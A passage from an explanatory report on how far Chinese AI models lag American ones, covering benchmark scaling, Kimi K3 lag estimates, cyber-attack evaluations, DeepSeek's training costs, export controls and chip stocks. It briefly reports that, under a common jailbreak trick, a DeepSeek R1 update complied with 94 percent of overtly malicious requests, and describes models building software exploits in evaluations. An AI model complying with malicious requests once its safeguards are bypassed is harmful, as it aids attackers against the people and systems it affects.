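| Two years later | 3.8 | 2.3 | 98% | 91% | 7 | 6 months |

The follower's lag never changed, but a journalist who followed only the scores would report that the leader pulled far ahead in the first year and that the follower almost caught up in the second.

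For the same reason, a gap of 3 percentage points doesn't always represent the same lead. At this rate of progress, going from 95 to 98 percent takes nearly four months, while going from 48.5 to 51.5 percent takes about two weeks.

The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that a single fixed set of tests is misleading because each benchmark belongs to an era. It used different tests for each era and set the best result in each to 100. On the tests of the GPT-3.5 era, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 averaged 39.9. Llama 3.1 closed that gap in July 2024, and by December those tests could no longer show much of a gap, with DeepSeek V3 at 94.1 and GPT-4o at 95.5.

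Whether a bounded or an unbounded scale is better depends on what the user needs. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks. This engineer's success rate can't go above 100 percent, so the difference between a cheap model and the best one matters less each year. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible and will keep benefiting from better models.

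The same test can also give either result, depending on whether models are compared by accuracy or by error rate. A model that is right 99 percent of the time scores less than one point below a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time, but it makes ten times as many mistakes. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, but there is no limit to how many times an error rate can be halved, so the developer with faster-growing compute stays ahead when progress is measured in halvings. The paper estimates that each halving takes about 90 times as much training compute. A government that wants AI in every clinic might reasonably use accuracy, while one that wants to automate research would learn more from counting halvings.

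Chinese progress may still be real. Results on a test with a maximum score will converge whether or not the trailing country is catching up, so their convergence is weak evidence either way. The fall in the Arena gap from 300 points to 39 is better evidence of catching up because Arena ratings have no upper limit, although easy questions can also shrink that gap by pushing votes toward 50–50.

### The Artificial Analysis indices

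The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for 25 percent in version 5.0.1. Tests in which the model completes a piece of work rather than answering a question carry 60 percent of the weight. The index has no separate test of hacking or advanced mathematics, and its material is mostly English text.

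The largest knowledge-work test, worth 15 percent of the index, gives models business projects with thousands of source files. The AI judges that grade the results are all versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini. Artificial Analysis uses several judges so that no model family benefits from grading its own work. This guards against bias among the three American companies' models, but the panel includes no Chinese model. Whether this lowers Chinese models' scores is unknown. The index also shrinks the gaps between models on this test. A lead of 100 rating points, which would be substantial on Arena's scale, adds only 0.75 points to the index.

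Artificial Analysis replaces tests that have become too easy for models, so scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. It has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes this as an estimate based on item response theory, the method behind the ECI. This method avoids hand-picked weights, but the Progress Index can still reflect only the skills that Artificial Analysis chooses to test.

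In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index to measure lags in days. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. The R1 figure matches the 4.3 months between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

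### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 renewed the argument over whether China had caught up. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that some analysts thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks". Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*, called it "a true frontier model" and the closest open models had come to the frontier since R1. In his view, R1 succeeded because DeepSeek adopted reasoning very quickly, while K3 succeeded because Moonshot did well at the ordinary work of scaling up data, algorithms and training tasks. If he is right, K3 is better evidence of lasting strength than R1, because it did not depend on one well-timed change of direction.

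Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Opus 4.8 was 49 days older than K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol only a week older, so a count of wins would put China less than two months behind. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cyber skills, biology, long documents or serious mathematics. Counting wins also gives a narrow win the same weight as a heavy defeat. Moonshot itself ranked K3 below GPT-5.6 Sol overall, even though K3 beat it on most of the tests.

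The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 then calculated the lag on two indices. On the Intelligence Index, where K3 ranked third, comparing it with the nearest American models above and below gave a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Comparing trend lines through each country's best models gave 2.9 months. Agent tasks and short coding tasks made up 58 percent of that index at the time, and scaling01 thought it measured everyday usefulness more than general capability.

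The ECI covers a wider range of skills, but it had no score for K3, so scaling01 first estimated one from K3's Intelligence Index score. A straight line fitted the two sets of scores badly, because the Intelligence Index stops at 100 and the ECI doesn't. Converting the Intelligence Index scores to logits cut the average error by 37 percent and gave K3 an ECI score of about 158. After Epoch AI released some early test results for K3, scaling01 combined them with some of Moonshot's own figures and lowered the estimate to 155.5. K3 was evidently better at what Artificial Analysis tests than at the rest of the ECI's benchmarks.

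K3 scored 155.5, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. That range is based on the two models' release dates and leaves out the uncertainty in K3's own score, which had a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that interval alone equals almost four months of progress.

| Measure of Kimi K3 | Method | Months behind |
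|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (scaling01) | Nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Intelligence Index (scaling01) | Trend lines | 2.9 |
| Progress Index (Raschka) | First closed model to reach K3's score | 3.1 |
| Estimated ECI (scaling01) | Nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Estimated ECI (scaling01) | Trend lines | 6.1 |
| FrontierMath (Epoch AI's early results) | Still below GPT-5.2 Pro, seven months older | At least 7 |

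The trend lines also led to opposite forecasts. On the Intelligence Index, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. On the ECI, they would never catch up, and would not reach the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

Moonshot and Z.ai still showed faster peak progress than the American companies when scaling01 converted the Intelligence Index scores to logits, so the ceiling at 100 does not explain the difference. Following may be easier than leading, and the index may measure skills that developers can easily train for. Distillation may also have contributed. Choosing the two fastest-improving Chinese companies would also make Chinese progress look faster than it was.

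K3 was much weaker at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running its own code on the target. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 for GLM-5.2, but all of its credit came from earlier stages. It never reached the last stage, which the best models reached in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

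The two institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it six and seven times. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the results are consistent with those from ExploitBench.

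In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this estimate with K3's release ten weeks later. K3's high general scores do not contradict the estimate, because its weakest results were in that area.

### How the lag varies by subject

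Chinese models have come closest to American ones in coding. K3 ranked first in an Arena competition for building web pages and was level with Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels for AI chips. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The test has 66 tasks, so the difference is less than one task. Coding results still vary, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did poorly on PortBench.

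In mathematics, the measured gap depends on how hard the problems are. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one student competition. On FrontierMath, which is far harder, K3 scored lower than a model released seven months earlier. The example of the two countries 1.5 logits apart predicts this pattern, because a gap in ability affects scores less on a nearly solved test than on a harder one.

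The lag has been longer in reasoning. It was about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, based on one data point, and about seven months on Epoch AI's furniture test. The furniture test uses 60 photographs of three builds, and Epoch AI reported that scores on it rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. When scores rise that fast, a seven-month lag can mean a gap of tens of percentage points.

Results differ widely between tests even within cybersecurity. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai's August model, GLM-5.3, reportedly outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test built on real software vulnerabilities, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Z.ai also reported that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old.

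Finding a security flaw is easier than building a working attack from it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could do both without human help. They work at Anthropic, which had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish. GLM-5.3 followed about four months later. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but its finding fits with Epoch AI's report in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

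*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) nevertheless puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, based on a cyber version of the ECI. A model can acquire an ability four months after the leader and still need longer to match the leader's overall level.

The range of 4 to 7 months that AISI gave in the summer is similar, although it fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On AISI's short tasks, V4 was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a simulated network, V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier when it came out, so V4's lag on that test must have been more than seven months.

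China's measured lag in any subject depends on which company's model the testers choose. CAISI matched Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to a December 2025 model overall but to a February 2026 model on cyber skills, so it was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general. Moonshot's K3 was further behind in hacking than in general.

### Cost per task

Leaderboards usually rank models by their best score, regardless of cost. AISI compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

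| Pair | American model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 per task | $6.12 per task |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $12.50 per task | $0.28 per task |

A user could make 44 attempts with V4 for the price of one with Opus 4.5. This matters most where success is easy to check, as it often is in hacking, because repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model. However, the comparison covers only tasks that both models solve reliably, and more attempts won't help with a task the model can't do. AISI also used advertised prices, which may differ from what it costs to run the models.

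Newer Chinese flagship models have less of a price advantage. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. Willison notes that GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same and Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model uses, and scaling01 judged K3's reasoning less efficient than that of the American models.

### From October to December 2026

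After K3, Chinese developers released few large models for about two months. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese writer 佘 (She Zongming, 2026) recalled that several top-ten lists became almost entirely American and that people began to ask whether Chinese models were finished. Then K3.1 Pro cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. By December 4, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap probably widened mainly because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, though changes to the index may also have contributed.

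The lag in months changed far less. Raschka found that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and 93 days, or about three months, behind on December 3, only because 29 more days had passed. If the lag is instead measured to October 23, when customers could first use K3.1 Pro, it was 52 days.

Among open-weight models, China is ahead. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, almost twice as far behind as China's K3.1 Pro.

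Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months. Raschka's is for K3.1 Pro on a broad mix of tests, while Epoch AI's is for GLM-5.3 on cyber skills. Epoch AI also published its estimate a week before K3.1 Pro came out.

K3.1 Pro may also be ahead of the July forecasts. On the ECI, scaling01 had expected Moonshot to reach 161, Mythos Preview's estimated score, around December 23. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 166, so if K3.1 Pro also matches it on this index, Moonshot passed 161 two months early. But K3's estimated ECI score fell by about three points once results from other tests came in, and K3.1 Pro's could also turn out lower than its Artificial Analysis results suggest.

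## What DeepSeek's low training cost showed

A lag in months doesn't show how much the follower spent to keep up. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million was a plausible cost for a single training run of V3, not R1, the model that made the news. In January 2025, many investors and officials took it as the cost of matching the best American AI, a small fraction of what DeepSeek's rivals were spending. If they had been right, America's advantage in money and chips would have been worth much less than they had assumed.

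### V3, R1 and the market's reaction

DeepSeek released V3, a general chat model, in December 2024 and rated it comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, which is the base version of V3 with further training in reasoning, so it works through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with the December version of OpenAI's o1, using published scores for o1 because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

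| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Math | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition math | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 2029 | 2061 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
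| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

Each model led on five of the ten tests, but R1's leads were all under three points, while o1 was well ahead on obscure facts and code editing. The two were about equal in math and contest programming, but o1 was better overall, as Epoch AI's index also suggests. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) complained in *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis report, that DeepSeek had left out benchmarks on which R1 didn't lead. The table doesn't support this, since o1 leads in half of its rows.

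On January 27, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost $593 billion in market value. StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* called it the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, more than double the previous record. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reported that Oracle fell roughly 15 percent, the power company Constellation Energy 20 percent, and its rival Vistra more than 25 percent. The fall in power companies' shares suggests that investors expected AI to need fewer data centers as well as fewer Nvidia chips.

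McKenna also reported that DeepSeek had spent only 3 to 5 percent of what o1 reportedly cost to develop. That figure compared the cost of a single training run of V3 with the cost of developing o1, a different kind of model. DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier, when markets paid little attention. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation. He suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, while o1's was hidden.

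Meyer (2025) reported that President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries". Two days after the crash, his nominee for commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators that DeepSeek had found ways around the chip controls. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025) reported that he promised a "very strong" response.

### Where the $5.6 million comes from

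DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it estimated the training cost by multiplying the total hours these chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip. It used the same method in the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
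|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training as an assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, an experimental first version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

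A simple calculation shows that V3's hours are plausible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Two of these run the token through the network, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

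Over the 2.664 million chip-hours of main training, each chip averaged roughly 340 trillion operations a second. That is about 35 percent of the H800's peak of about 990 trillion in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. This result is believable because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. If DeepSeek had reported a tenth of the hours, its chips would have had to run at more than three times their maximum speed.

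This check still relies on DeepSeek's own count of tokens. The weights are public, so anyone can count the parameters, but Amodei notes that outsiders can't verify how much text DeepSeek used. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text, it would have needed about twice as many hours.

### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that its $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and data collection. DeepSeek never had to restart the final run from an earlier point, but it first had to find a design that worked. According to Patel and colleagues, one of V3's main innovations took a team several months to develop. The last stage of V3's training used reasoning examples from an internal model of the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours reported for that stage apparently don't include the time spent training that model.

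The $2 an hour stands in for the cost of the chips, but DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centers. Patel and colleagues estimated that it had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million. The total is about 450 times the cost of the V3 run. However, DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two companies also used them for other research, serving customers and trading.

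Amodei valued the 50,000 chips at about $1 billion. He relied partly on SemiAnalysis for his account of DeepSeek's chips, so the two estimates aren't independent. They imply a price of $20,000 to $32,000 per chip. At that price, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost $41 million to $66 million to buy, so $5.6 million would have been enough to rent them for the final run but not to buy them.

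The $294,000 figure for R1 has the same limits, since it excludes the cost of V3 and of trial runs on a smaller model. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek didn't disclose how much computing R1 used because doing so would reveal that it had more chips than it admitted. But the GPU hours it later published for R1 were only 5 percent of V3's. This fits Amodei's guess that R1 was "probably very cheap" to make once V3 existed.

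### How DeepSeek saved computing

V3's largest saving came from using a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token to only a few expert subnetworks. Kimi K3 uses the same design. If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, training would have taken about 18 times as many operations. The saving for a given level of ability is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters would probably have been better. The method can fail if a few experts get most of the tokens, so DeepSeek adjusted the routing after every training step, making overloaded experts less likely to receive tokens and underused ones more likely. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixtures of experts in language models back to a Google translation system from 2020 and concludes that V3's design built on earlier work.

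While a model writes, it stores data about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. DeepSeek also compressed this data in V3, to about a fifteenth of its usual size according to Patel and colleagues. The compression mostly makes the model cheaper to run, so it explains little of the low training cost. It does help when training requires the model to write many long answers, as it did for R1.

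DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers (FP8) instead of 16-bit ones for much of the arithmetic in V3's training. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and the chip can process them about twice as fast. DeepSeek described V3 as the first demonstration of FP8 training on an extremely large model, while Patel and colleagues said that leading American companies had been doing it for some time. DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. This was especially useful on the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

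R1's reasoning came from reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked them, for example by comparing a number with the correct one or running code against tests. Each answer then received a score:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards,

where r is the answer's own reward. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that four of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. The usual method needs a second model of similar size to predict rewards, and comparing answers with each other makes that model unnecessary. R1-Zero, which learned in this way without any human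 examples of reasoning, went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024. The method works much less well for tasks such as writing, where no program can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Had chip controls failed?

People who thought the controls had failed drew opposite conclusions about what to do next. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the rules might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley also called DeepSeek "an export control failure", but blamed the government for closing a loophole too late.

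The history of the H800 supports the senators on this point. The original October 2022 rules allowed its sale to China, and the US government did not ban it until a year later. Nvidia confirmed that the H800s used for R1 arrived before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on legally purchased chips that calculated as fast as the best American ones. This also weakens Lutnick's claim of evasion, although Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek also had access to about 10,000 H100s, which the controls had always banned.

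Brookings' argument is harder to judge. DeepSeek designed some of its software around the H800's slow connections, so the controls shaped at least part of its work. But every developer has a reason to make training cheaper, and Amodei denied that scarcity was the main cause, because DeepSeek had a fairly large number of chips. In January 2026, the House Select Committee on China (2026) also reported that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial partner and given it technical support. The committee credited that support with enabling DeepSeek to reach the frontier, a stronger claim than the evidence in DeepSeek's papers supports.

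Others expected the controls to work with a delay. Chips bought before a ban remain useful for years, so a ban matters more once developers need larger and newer clusters. Amodei expected the gap in computing power to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters. He also thought R1 came out at a "crossover point", when reasoning models were so new that a little spending produced large gains. He expected few companies to keep up once spending grew.

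Later results give this argument mixed support. In the threshold study of 17 benchmarks, the lag grew after R1, but on the Progress Index, Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier in July 2026 than R1 had been. American companies had spent far more on training by then, so Amodei's prediction that rivals would soon fall behind was at least partly wrong.

The controls also changed, which makes it hard to test whether they would have worked with time. Trump approved sales of Nvidia's more advanced H200 to China, and members of Congress opposed the decision in a letter (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026). They argued that years of controls had left China unable to make the advanced chips its AI industry needed. Five months later, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul,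 2026). LongCat showed that Chinese chips could be used to train a popular model, but not that China could make enough of them to match American developers.

### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Amodei argued that V3 was no cheaper than the normal trend would predict. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. American companies had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet and similar models nine to 12 months before DeepSeek trained V3, so an equally good model should have cost about a third to a quarter as much by then. Amodei also judged V3 to be less capable, by the equivalent of another factor of two in cost, so he expected it to cost a sixth to an eighth as much as the older models. V3's $5.6 million fits that trend if the older model cost about $34 million to $45 million. Amodei disclosed only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's".

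Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports chip controls, and both his discount for V3's quality and his rate of decline are rough guesses. Without the discount, the expected cost would double to about $11 million, and V3 would look cheaper than the trend predicts. Patel and colleagues agreed that costs were falling about fourfold a year, but stressed that DeepSeek had been first to reach this combination of cost and ability. Even so, a six- to eightfold saving is far smaller than the 20- to 33-fold saving implied by the comparison with o1.

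By September 2025, an American company had a cheaper model than DeepSeek's. CAISI compared R1, its May update and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. In its cost comparison, the American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. This result supports Amodei's prediction that American companies would soon achieve similar savings. However, CAISI measured what users paid, which also depends on a company's profit margin and how efficiently it runs the model. In 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on most of CAISI's tests, so neither country has had a lasting price advantage.

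Although R1 had nearly tied with o1, CAISI found that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind". CAISI also found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, R1's May update complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A developer can reduce that weakness with more safety training, so it is weak evidence of how far behind DeepSeek was in ability.

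OpenAI had also reduced the risk for DeepSeek and other rivals by showing in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked. DeepSeek's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek denied adding them on purpose. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the R1 paper, could not rule out that R1 had learned from OpenAI's outputs. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the results suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without them.

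DeepSeek showed how cheaply a trailing developer can improve its models by training them on a stronger model's answers. It trained several smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, many of them reasoning examples produced while developing R1, and the trained models outperformed the originals. American companies could also save money by building on R1 and DeepSeek's published methods.

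### What the cost of one run says about a national gap

The cost of a training run suggests how many organizations can reach a given level of capability. If 2,048 chips can produce a model like V3 in two months, a country doesn't need a company the size of Microsoft to stay within a year of the frontier. This helps explain why, as Gul notes, dozens of Chinese companies now make competitive models.

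DeepSeek's low training cost is a much weaker guide to which country will lead. If one developer has ten times as many chips as another and both adopt a method that makes training eight times as efficient, the first still has ten times the effective computing power of the second. Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 assumed that developers would use such savings to buy fewer chips. Amodei expected developers to train better models instead, and the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 suggests that he was right. A cheaper method narrows the gap only while the leader can't copy it, and American developers could copy DeepSeek's methods because it had published them.

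The costs of two training runs are also comparable only if the models are similar in ability and date and the costs are counted the same way. Even then, the comparison would leave out the chips available for experiments, larger models and serving users. The V3 run used about 4 percent of the chips that DeepSeek is thought to have had, so the other 96 percent are a better guide to what it could do next.

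## Estimating each country's stock of AI chips

A country's stock of AI chips limits how large a model its developers can train, how many ideas they can test and how many people can use their models. Analysts call the combined processing power of these chips compute. It is easier to measure than talent or know-how because a handful of companies make the chips, each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the biggest sellers publish their revenue. US export controls also target chips, so estimating the stock helps show whether the controls are working.

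At the end of 2025, the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents of compute. China had about 2 million, and Chinese companies rented perhaps another million abroad. The American figure comes mostly from company reports. The Chinese figure is much less certain, because nobody publishes reliable data on smuggling or foreign rentals.

### How analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents

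To add up different chips, analysts usually divide each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. The H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, can do about 296 trillion, or 15 percent as many. A million H20s therefore count as 150,000 H100-equivalents.

This unit suits training, where calculation speed is usually the main limit. When a model is running, the limit is often memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from memory per second. To write each new token, the chip has to read the model's active parameters and the stored data about the conversation, so it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second and the H100 reads 3.35, so by this measure a million H20s are equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

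| Chip | Processing speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The choice of unit greatly changes the Chinese total. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025. These count as 224,000 H100-equivalents by speed but 1.8 million by bandwidth. The choice matters less for Huawei's 910C. China has about 650,000 of these chips, which count as 499,000 H100-equivalents by speed and about 620,000 by bandwidth.

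Bandwidth alone is also an incomplete measure of serving capacity, because processing the user's request depends more on calculation. Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index combines calculation, memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on this index, while 8-bit processing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Counting data centers

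The bottom-up method is to list data centers and add up their chips. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements, the web and the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. They included systems that, when they opened, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. For each system, they looked up the number and type of chips and multiplied the number by the advertised speed of that type. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance on their list and China had 15 percent.

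The list covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues think the national shares are still broadly representative, but this is true only if they found about the same proportion of each country's capacity. If they found 20 percent of American capacity and 10 percent of Chinese capacity, the real American lead would be 2.5 to 1, not 5 to 1. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used similar data from Epoch AI, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure.

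Satellite images can show some of what companies don't announce. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks each building of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. Analysts judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because it was structurally complete and the image showed streaks of color over the cooling fans. Such streaks appear when an object moves while the satellite is recording, so the fans were turning. The number and type of cooling units suggest how much heat the building can remove, and therefore how much power its chips use. For a later building, the analysts relied partly on a local government notice about a completion filing.

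Epoch AI estimated that by August 2026 the site had 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Satellites cannot show which chips are inside a building or whether the racks are full, so Epoch AI assumed a mix of Ascend 910B and 910C chips and, for some of its figures, used a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the surrounding district.

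### Counting chips

The top-down method starts with chips instead of buildings. Analysts add legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production, then subtract chips that have failed or gone out of use. To estimate what Chinese developers can use, and not only what is in China, they also add chips rented abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria's spring 2026 analysis for ChinaTalk, applies this method to chips acquired through 2025.

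| Source of China's compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. It is probably too wide, because the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Zakaria didn't subtract retired chips, but the A100s and A800s that China bought up to 2023 make up less than 4 percent of the total, so subtracting all of them would barely change it.

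### Legal sales and the rules of late 2026

Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses earnings reports, analysts' estimates and prices to estimate the number of chips. The Chinese share is easier to identify because Nvidia makes special models for China.

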